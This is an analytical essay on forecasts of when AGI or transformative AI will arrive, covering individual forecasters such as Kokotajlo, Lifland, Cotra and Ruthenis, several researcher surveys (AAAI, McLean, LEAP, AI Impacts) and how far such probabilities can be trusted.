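The early entries are less exact than they look. The 2070 median for Kokotajlo in 2018 is Lifland's later rough estimate, based on the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave that year of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Another forecast, from November 2020, was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

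Researchers have revised their forecasts because of changes to their forecasting models as well as progress in AI. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 after AI models did much better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than he had predicted. But his move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 came partly from correcting the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The group's December 2025 update, *AI Futures Model*, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. According to the update, improvements to the modelling had changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI had.

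In that update, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and developers might run short of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050.

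AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In an interview recorded at the end of July, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research and development (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

AI Futures Project's latest forecast, from 16 August 2026, relies most on how much AI speeds up programmers. It includes a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI as without it, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

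The forecast depends mostly on how fast the speedup is growing, and less on where it starts. METR had measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though it believed these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would take 6.6 doublings and delay the result by only a year, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by almost two years. The best data on the growth rate come from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

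Kokotajlo found it striking that two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive because he guessed the inputs for all three methods himself, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

The August forecasts are also conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, without laws, treaties or voluntary pauses slowing it. Previously, some members of the group had assumed this condition while the documentation implied the opposite, so a small change between the April and August numbers could come from the new condition. The forecasts also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra. When a reader asked whether the model had influenced them, one forecaster said no, because the group already expects a stronger model every few months.

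Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, but their forecasts have not converged. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed this out when Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was less than two and a half years away, and one of the forecasters replied that it was causing "angst". Lifland has attributed part of the gap to a disagreement about how quickly AI is getting better at choosing research directions. For the date of an automated coder, though, he told a reader of AI Futures Project that the biggest difference outside the model was probably "vibes". Progress in coding agents makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer.

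None of these medians depends on LLMs being the route. Kokotajlo has discussed whether they will be, but has not given a probability. In December 2025 he thought it "quite plausible" that hugely scaled-up versions of current systems could automate all or almost all of AI research and development. He was unimpressed by most arguments about the paradigm's limits, and took seriously only those about continual learning and the amount of data that models need. He argued that even these limits might not matter, because a company could regularly update its models' weights and collect experience from every deployed copy. He also expects automated research to produce new paradigms soon afterwards, so he thinks superintelligence may come from something other than LLMs.

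### Cotra, Clark and better-known names

Cotra's dates have also moved much earlier since 2022, when her median for transformative AI was 2040. Greenblatt reports that her median is now early 2030 for AI research parity and mid-2032 for production parity, which extends the same comparison to the physical work of making chips, robots and power. Production parity is probably the closer match to transformative AI, since an economy could hardly reach it without enormous changes. Greenblatt's own median for a similar milestone, which also covers fighting wars, is late 2034.

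Cotra also makes shorter-term forecasts. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March this forecast already seemed clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She thought for a while that this was wrong too, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous.

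Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gives a higher near-term probability than any of the forecasters above. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave about a 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. This is close to Greenblatt's full automation, and Clark's probability is more than twice as high. If his 30% "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his estimates imply a 43% chance ((0.60 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30)) of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened before that year.

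FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts by 15 people and groups of when AI of any architecture will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasters include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. FutureSearch acknowledges that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely.

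Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The forecasters may have moved in the same direction partly because they read the same news and each other's posts. For example, Kokotajlo says he partly defers to Lifland's and Greenblatt's estimates of how fast programmers are speeding up.

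### Ruthenis's four scenarios

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, starts from the architecture and leaves dates for later. He thinks LLMs treat each problem as a mixture of similar problems from their training, which would explain why model after model has failed at simple trick riddles. He is unsure whether further improvement will cure this, and gives a credence to each of four possibilities:

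- LLMs are already generally intelligent, and steady progress will take them to superintelligence (5%).
- They are missing something, but will acquire it in a sudden jump as they improve (10%).
- They will never acquire it, but can automate research on LLMs anyway, which ends in a system with a baffling mix of strengths and weaknesses (5%).
- They will never acquire it and cannot automate that research either (80%).

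The first two add up to the 15% in the table. No other forecaster here gives a figure closer to a credence in the sufficiency claim, though Ruthenis is asking about AGI rather than transformative AI. The third possibility might count as transformative AI but not AGI, because a system that automated its own development and could do a thousand years' worth of familiar work in hours might transform the economy while still failing at riddles. Counting it would raise his credence to 20%, or possibly slightly higher, because at one point he includes the more disappointing versions of this possibility in the 80%.

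He gives the numbers to show what he means by words such as "most" and "implausible", and warns that he won't stand by their exact values. Kent wanted intelligence analysts to clarify their words with numbers in roughly the same way.

For the first scenario, Ruthenis accepts Greenblatt's earlier forecast of a 15% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 and a 45% chance by the start of 2033. He gives this scenario a 5% probability, so it adds only 0.75 percentage points (0.05 × 0.15) to his probability of full automation by the start of 2029. The second scenario could add much more, because he thinks the sudden jump may come well before 2030, but he gives no probabilities for when it would happen.

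However, Ruthenis does not expect a long wait for AGI. He finds it implausible that a better paradigm will take more than ten years to appear, and on some days his lower limit is zero years. His views on LLMs are close to LeCun's, but his timeline may be closer to Greenblatt's.

### What each kind of statement conveys and hides

A median date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Lifland, for example, gave mid-2032 as his median for an automated coder, which was six and a half years away at the time. His 10th percentile was a year and a half away and his 90th was 59 years away, so he saw a one in ten chance that it would take until at least 2085.

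Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each stage has a median of one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is 11 years. Subtracting the first stage's median from the project's gives ten years for the second stage, instead of one. Greenblatt's median for top-expert AI is about three and a half years after his median for research parity. Yet if parity comes before 2035, he expects the gap to be only about 1.75 years, partly for this reason and partly because he thinks early parity would make the next step faster.

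Some journalists have mistaken the mode, the single most likely year, for the median. *AI 2027* is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's most likely year, though his median was 2028 by the time it came out. When the group published its new model, The Guardian and other newspapers compared his old mode with the new model's median, which was based on Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median had shifted later by less than three years.

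A percentile range shows how uncertain a forecaster is but not why. Lifland's tail to 2085 could include futures in which LLMs stall or chips or money run out, as well as some allowance for errors in his reasoning, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks it is that LLMs are insufficient. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that, in an interview about *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo gave a median of 2029 and a 10–20% chance that AI progress would reach a long plateau. This is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the architecture or something else would cause the plateau.

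A probability by a given date is the easiest form to use in planning and to check afterwards, but it doesn't show what the researcher expects in later years. Greenblatt's 26% by the end of 2028 is consistent with a median of 2031, which is roughly what he has, but it would be equally consistent with a median of 2060. Probabilities for two dates are much more informative. Halstead gives 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035, so he expects an automated coder soon but sees a one in five chance that it takes more than eight years, even if nobody slows AI down.

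A single detailed scenario, such as *AI 2027*, shows how events might lead to one another, which a probability does not, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *50* (2026), saying the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Alexander, who helped write it, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. Ruthenis's four scenarios avoid the problem because they cover every possibility and their probabilities add up to 100%. But those probabilities depend heavily on where he draws the boundaries between scenarios, and he leaves most of the dates open.

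Verbal estimates can explain a researcher's reasoning without making clear how confident the researcher is. Kokotajlo's phrase "quite plausible", used about scaled-up current systems, could mean 20% or 70%. Byrnes has weaker doubts about LLMs than Marcus does, but this comparison doesn't give a number for either of them. If Marcus's doubt is at 99%, Byrnes's could be at 95% or 60%, which would justify very different plans.

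Other people give no estimate. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. The ones who make no predictions may not know, or they may not want to be proved wrong, and outsiders can't tell which. Kokotajlo, who puts numbers on almost everything else, says "I just don't know" about whether human-level continual learning is only a few years away. His refusal to give a number here shows which part of his forecast he is least confident in.

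Greenblatt is also likely to change his numbers considerably on further thought, but he doesn't round them because he expects that rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse. An unrounded guess may be a little more accurate on average, even if later revisions change it by more than rounding would have.

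## What surveys of researchers have found

Most surveys ask researchers when AGI will arrive, not which approach will produce it. At least two studies have asked about the approach. One surveyed members of a society of AI researchers, and most respondents doubted that current approaches would be enough. Another interviewed AI safety researchers, and more of them expected something like today's LLMs to lead to AGI than did not. The studies asked different questions, so the same person could have given the more common answer in both.

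### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most (76%) thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

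Probably far fewer than 475 people answered that question, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives 36% for another topic. Most of the published percentages on ethics and safety are multiples of 1/160 (49.38%, for example, is 79/160), so about 160 people seem to have answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI question, the 76% represents about 120 people.

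The 160 respondents chose to answer, and researchers with strong opinions about AGI, in either direction, may have been more likely to do so. AAAI gives the same warning about its results on embodied AI. This self-selection matters more than the small sample size, since a random sample of 160 would usually come within seven percentage points of the true figure.

The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If they gave current approaches a 5% chance on average and the other respondents gave them 55%, the average credence would be 17%. With 20% and 70% instead, it would be 32%. Both are possible, since participants in the experiments by Juanchich and her colleagues took "unlikely" to mean about 24% on average. The answers show that most respondents were doubtful, but not how doubtful.

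The phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. If Priya's credences for AGI were similar to those she gave for transformative AI, she might answer "very unlikely" if she pictured only a bigger transformer (5%) and "unlikely" if she pictured an agent (40%). If she counted continual learning as a current approach, she would have a credence of 65% and be among the 24% who chose neither answer.

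The question gave no date, so the answers are little evidence of when respondents expect AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 from an LLM with one important addition could answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who expects no AGI this century. Most respondents were academics from across AI research, including people who work on logic, planning and robots. Some AI safety researchers may have answered, but the survey wasn't aimed at them.

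The answers are also old for this field. AAAI published them in March 2025, three months after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. Respondents who judged "current approaches" by the chatbots of 2024 were judging much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so they may or may not give the same answer today.

#### How the press reported it

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to language models in its title but to "existing AI systems" in its text. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of scientists doubted the scaling of large language models, but AAAI's question was broader. Fortune (2025) quotes the question more accurately but presents the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling up LLMs will not lead to human-level AI.

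IBM's *Beyond big models* instead reports that most of the researchers thought deep learning alone would not be enough. That would be a much stronger claim, because someone can expect LLMs to fall short and another kind of deep learning to succeed, as LeCun does. The headline of Ticong's (2025) *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* makes the strongest claim, that 76% of AI researchers call AGI itself an "unrealistic goal", although the article then ties this to existing transformers. Under that headline, a respondent who expects a new design to produce AGI within five years would count as a sceptic about AGI.

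#### Symbolic techniques

IBM's version may also draw on a question about symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. AAAI asked what percentage of symbolic techniques, at minimum, would be needed for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 24.8% said at least 75%.

These answers are hard to interpret because "50% symbolic" could refer to a system's code, its computing time or the importance of each part. An LLM that writes and runs its own programs might already qualify on some of these measures. The respondents had also chosen to answer questions about reasoning, and 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. Only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so many who expected symbolic techniques to be necessary evidently did not have a strict logical system in mind.

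### McLean's interviews with safety researchers

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what form they thought the first human-level AI would most likely take (their "modal guess"). He defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person.

Seven respondents gave answers implying that the first human-level AI would not be radically different from transformer-based LLMs such as GPT-4. They did not expect scale alone to be enough. They thought such a system would almost certainly need, at a minimum, changes to the architecture and training, better reinforcement learning, and scaffolding to help it make and carry out plans. Four others leaned towards a quite different kind of system.

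This leaves six of the 17 people whom McLean counted in neither group. He warns that people not counted as holding a view did not necessarily disagree with it, because not every interview covered every topic. If all six had been asked to choose, the number expecting an LLM could have been anywhere from 7 to 13, or 41% to 76%.

A modal guess can also have a probability well below 50%. If a researcher gives a 40% chance to an LLM with additions, 35% to another kind of deep learning and 25% to everything else, her modal guess is the LLM with additions, even though she thinks the first human-level AI will probably be something else. McLean's seven may therefore include people who would have given the current paradigm less than 50%.

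McLean's question allowed for additions, while AAAI's was about scaling. A researcher who thinks an LLM needs better memory and training before it can reach human level could have been among both McLean's seven and AAAI's 76%. The results are therefore weaker evidence of a split between safety researchers and other AI researchers than they first appear.

#### Why some expected something else

Adam Gleave, one of the people McLean interviewed, pointed out that developers would eventually run out of training data. There might be enough to reach human-level AI, but if not, getting there would take a different kind of system that learns more efficiently. Gleave was also unsure whether a model trained on short tasks, such as solving a textbook problem, could learn to do long ones, such as writing the textbook.

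Both points look weaker now. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, so its progress no longer depends only on the supply of human text. The task horizons that METR measures have grown from minutes to hours, but mostly on tasks whose results a computer can check, unlike writing a good textbook.

Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, compared LLMs with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, because it was the exciting breakthrough of the time. Filan thought people might be making the same mistake about LLMs, and that AGI might be about as different from LLMs as LLMs are from AlphaGo.

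The comparison is a good reason not to treat the most impressive current system as the last step. Whether it counts against LLMs as McLean's seven imagined them is less clear. Filan himself noted that AlphaGo and LLMs have a similar structure, with reinforcement learning on top of training on human examples. Reasoning models, which succeeded the first chatbots, have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning. They borrowed heavily from the older approach but are still LLMs.

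Filan also doubted that a human-level LLM would necessarily transform the economy. He imagined that Google could hire unlimited graduates. It would soon run out of people to supervise them, and if the graduates were LLMs, they could not build phones or maintain servers. The point about supervision assumes that LLMs could not supervise one another, which may be wrong. The example still shows why an answer about human-level AI cannot be treated as an answer about transformative AI.

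Ryan Greenblatt told McLean that a transformative model might need to reason in something other than language. He thought this would probably require a more deeply recurrent network that could store and work on abstract ideas without writing them down. Genewein and colleagues would call that an evolution of the current paradigm. In later estimates, Greenblatt put LLMs at 65% if full automation comes before 2035.

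#### Krueger's estimate for deep learning

McLean also discussed with four of the experts whether human-level AI would be a neural network, and three thought it most likely would be. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that deep learning had produced all the breakthroughs since 2010 and that there was no reason to expect this to change before human-level AI. Nora Belrose thought that deep learning works partly because it has captured some of the main principles of how the brain works.

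David Krueger was less sure, giving a 60–80% chance that people will build human-level AI primarily from deep learning. He thought that transformer-like models might make up the largest single share of the system, but that it would also contain many components not yet invented. For example, it might consist of many different neural networks that exchange information and sometimes work as one. Researchers often abandon such designs because they take too much adjustment to get working, but Krueger expected AI to automate the adjustment.

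Krueger's credence in narrower routes such as LLMs can be no higher than his figure, and could be far lower. It is unclear whether he assumed that people will eventually build human-level AI, so his figure may not be directly comparable with an unconditional credence such as Ruthenis's 15%.

### Studying LLMs however likely they are

Two of McLean's seven respondents thought that safety researchers should focus on the current paradigm regardless of how likely it is to produce human-level AI. Researchers can run experiments on LLMs and see how they go wrong, but they can't do the same with a system nobody has designed, and they may not be able to predict what would make it safe. McLean illustrates the argument with a pedestrian who is more likely to die of heart disease than in an accident but should still concentrate on the truck heading towards her.

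The argument compares how much good a year of research would do in each case. Suppose that a year spent on LLMs would reduce the risk from AI by 10% if LLMs turn out to be the route to human-level AI, and by nothing if they don't. A year spent preparing for an unknown design would reduce the risk by 1% if something else is the route, because most of the preparation would be for the wrong design. If p is the probability that LLMs are the route, studying LLMs does more good on average when

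10p > 1(1 − p), or p > 1/11.

If these invented figures were right, a researcher who gave LLMs only a 20% chance should therefore still study them. But the argument doesn't work "regardless" of the probability, because at 5% the same researcher should prepare for the unknown design. This is harder to see in the truck example because the danger is already visible and close. A pedestrian would have less reason to jump if she were almost sure the truck would turn off before it reached her.

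The figures also depend on what other people are working on. If thousands of researchers already study LLMs, the easiest discoveries may already have been made, and another year of work might reduce the risk by only 0.5%. The threshold for p would then rise to two thirds (from 0.5p > 1 − p). It would fall again if work on LLMs also helped with other designs, for instance by showing researchers how to test any system that hides what it is doing.

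Researchers may be able to study a future paradigm before anyone builds it. Byrnes, for example, studies the safety of brain-like AI. He can use neuroscience to guess how it would work, which is harder than testing a real system but not hopeless. Waiting until someone invents the new paradigm would make sense only if that left enough time to study it before it became dangerous, but Alexander expects companies to develop a promising new paradigm very quickly.

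This argument also makes it risky to infer what researchers believe from the systems they study. Byrnes's guess that more than 95% of the field sees LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence may be too high, because some people may just be studying the systems that exist. Four of the 17 people McLean spoke to openly leaned towards something quite different, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's figure, though the sample is small and the conversations took place before Byrnes made his guess.

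### When researchers expect AGI

Surveys about dates have had many more respondents, but none of the results in the following table depends on which architecture gets there first.

| Respondents | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI that could automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |
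| Authors of AI papers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Authors of AI papers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |

#### The safety leaders

The 59 respondents attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field of catastrophic risk, and agreed to have their answers published. About 73% put at least a 50% chance on AGI by 2035, and 22% did so by 2030. Respondents' medians ranged from 2027 to 2045. Only 48 people answered the question about a 25% chance, so the 2030 and 2033 figures in the table come from slightly different groups.

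Half of the respondents gave a median year for AGI between 2031 and 2036. This range measures how much they disagreed with one another, not how unsure each of them was. One forecaster's uncertainty can be much wider. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195.

Researchers can measure both kinds of uncertainty when a survey asks each person for a range. The total variance in the forecasts is

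average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

Forecasting Research's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks for such ranges. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the spread of people's central answers accounted for about half of the total variance on average across the panel's questions, and the uncertainty within individual ranges accounted for the rest. The spread of central answers may account for much less of the variance on questions about AGI, where one person's range can cover a century.

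The leaders' dates are fairly early but still leave time for a new paradigm. Alexander's version of Lindy's law gives a chance of 7/(9 + 7), or about 44%, of another discovery like the transformer within the seven years to 2033. A leader could expect AGI in 2033 because LLMs are improving quickly, or because researchers are likely to find something better soon. The leaders answered questions about the probability of catastrophe, the date of AGI and where to direct resources, and none of their answers shows which of these reasons they had.

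#### Forecasting Research's panel

LEAP includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts and superforecasters both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with medians of 2050 and 2047 respectively. According to Murphy and colleagues, the great majority of the panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

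In the same wave, Forecasting Research asked a question that comes closer to transformative AI. Panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI uses both the agricultural and industrial revolutions as benchmarks, so levels 9 and 10 are probably the best match.

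On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and an 11% chance to level 10, a total of 35%. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%. Level 8 was the most popular level among experts, with 35%.

These probabilities are higher than the panel's answers about AGI suggest. The median expert's figures for AGI imply only a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers raise an average. Panelists may also expect AI to transform society without meeting the panel's demanding definition of AGI, or before most of the panel agrees that AI has met it. If so, it would be a mistake to use the AGI median of 2050 as the panel's date for transformative AI.

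Experts had become slightly more confident in a large impact since the first wave in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

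Forecasting Research also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of the highlights does not include the answers, which could show how many panelists regard the limits of current architectures as an obstacle and how many worry more about electricity, money or regulation. But a panelist could name a new architecture as an important factor without saying how likely it is that AGI will need one.

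It is unclear whether anyone has surveyed AI safety researchers directly about the current architecture on a larger scale than McLean did.

#### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In 2023 it invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. Some of them estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when it will be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

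The order is surprising. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task they should also be able to do every occupation. If T is the event that machines can do every task by a given year and O the event that they can do every occupation, T implies O, and so

P(O) ≥ P(T).

The median date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. In 2022 the gap was even larger, with medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Each person answered only one of the two questions, so the gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. But the two groups were large and similar, so the wording must have caused most of the difference.

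Respondents may have pictured a short, well-defined piece of work when they read "task", such as translating a page, but everything a surgeon or teacher does when they read "occupation", including the responsibility and trust involved. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, although the question was about what would be possible. Whatever the reason, quoting only 2047 or only 2116 as "when AI researchers expect AGI" hides an uncertainty of several decades.

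### Who takes part

Critics of the February 2026 survey objected that the summit's organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views. One guessed that this group represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Others thought more representation was needed from other groups, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Another complaint was that "AI safety leaders" is an inaccurate label, because people at such a large gathering vary too much in their level of leadership.

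Some of these critics also worried that the summit's reading list had influenced the answers. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the list, and that many would already have thought about the questions. The critics were mostly worried about the answers on which risks deserve more resources. The list is less likely to have much changed attendees' estimates of when AGI will arrive.

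The more serious problem for the dates is that people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to make AI safety their career. A survey of safety leaders would therefore find early dates even if AI researchers as a whole expected late ones. The leaders may still be right, since people who study a question closely may have better evidence about it, but their median is not an unbiased estimate of what the wider field expects.

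A survey that over-represents people who expect transformative AI soon may not over-represent people who expect current architectures to produce it. Ruthenis expects LLMs to fail but thinks a better paradigm could come within ten years, so he has as much reason to worry about AI as someone who expects LLMs to succeed. A survey of safety researchers could leave out nearly everyone who doesn't expect transformative AI for a long time and still include many people who doubt LLMs.

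McLean's interviews had a similar gap. He chose people who were senior, easy to reach, and varied in their opinions and backgrounds. Everyone he interviewed was at least somewhat worried about existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. He thought MIRI's absence was especially unfortunate because several interviewees criticised the organisation.

AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group in 2023, but only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted took part. Half of the respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection from Thomas Dietterich, one of the researchers contacted and a former AAAI president who also sat on the panel behind AAAI's own study. He argued that asking for the probability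 of human extinction from AI already promotes the idea that AI could cause it.

Asking when AGI will arrive might likewise suggest that it will. Forecasting Research partly avoids this by first asking for the probability that AGI will arrive before 2100.

AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that critics have underestimated its methods, perhaps because it described the 2022 survey too briefly. One result from the 2023 survey supports this argument, as respondents from the four publication venues added that year had similar opinions to those from the original two. The choice of venues therefore seems to have made little difference, but the comparison can't show whether people who ignored the invitation would have answered differently.

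The safety leaders' dates are earlier and much closer together than those of the authors AI Impacts surveyed. Half of the authors' medians for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. Some of the gap must come from selection. But the leaders also answered more than two years later, after large improvements in AI, and their definition required automating only 90% of roles instead of every task or occupation. The last few jobs could take much longer to automate than the rest. Measuring these effects separately would require asking both groups the same questions at the same time.

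### The misreported LEAP question

A survey can also mislead when its organisers report the results as answers to a slightly different question from the one they asked. In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each description best matched what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's original report presented these percentages as probabilities, including a 28% chance of the slow scenario.

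In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal explained why this was wrong. Suppose Priya is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the slow and moderate descriptions, and expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow". She should answer 30%, even though she has no doubt about AI progress. Omar thinks there is a 30% chance that progress will be so slow that everyone chooses "slow", and a 70% chance that nobody does. He would also answer 30% if he gave the average of these outcomes, but 0% if he gave the most likely one.

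The answer equals a probability only in a special case. If a panelist gives an average, then

expected share choosing "slow" = Σ P(outcome) × share choosing "slow" given that outcome.

This equals the probability of the slow scenario only if the panel's disagreements in 2030 cancel out, for example if everyone can tell which scenario happened. That is unlikely when the scenarios describe complicated futures. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, credit the institute with revising both the report and the announcement after the criticism.

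Another dispute was about the scenarios themselves. In the slow one, household robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Some critics thought even this was very fast progress. A panelist who expected less had no slower scenario to choose, so their answer would have counted as a prediction of "slow". A defender of the survey replied that most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025.

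The institute's later question about AGI also relies on the panel's judgement, but this time panelists estimate the probability that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A panelist who was certain that 60% of the panel would agree by then would answer 100%, and one who was certain that only 40% would agree would answer 0%.

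## How far the stated numbers can be trusted

Even if a survey asks a clear question and reports the answers accurately, those answers can be badly wrong. Nobody can yet check forecasts about transformative AI against what happens, so the main evidence of a forecaster's reliability is their record on questions whose answers are now known.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for her other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, because it involves grouping those near 70% and counting how many came true.

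A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Saying "30%" every day scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01.

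A single event is weak evidence of which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose some independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, and Ben correctly says 30% for each while Anna says 50%. Anna gets the better Brier score if more than 40% of the events happen. The chance of that is 30% with one event and about 4% with 60. Transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasts of its arrival can never be compared over 60 events.

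### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were writing about human extinction caused by AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a good record of personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

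A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's agriculture. Forecasters have no similar theory or data for AI, whose future depends on inventions and governments as well as physics.

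These estimates rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters spend months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The reasons they gave were mostly speculation that a non-expert could also have offered.

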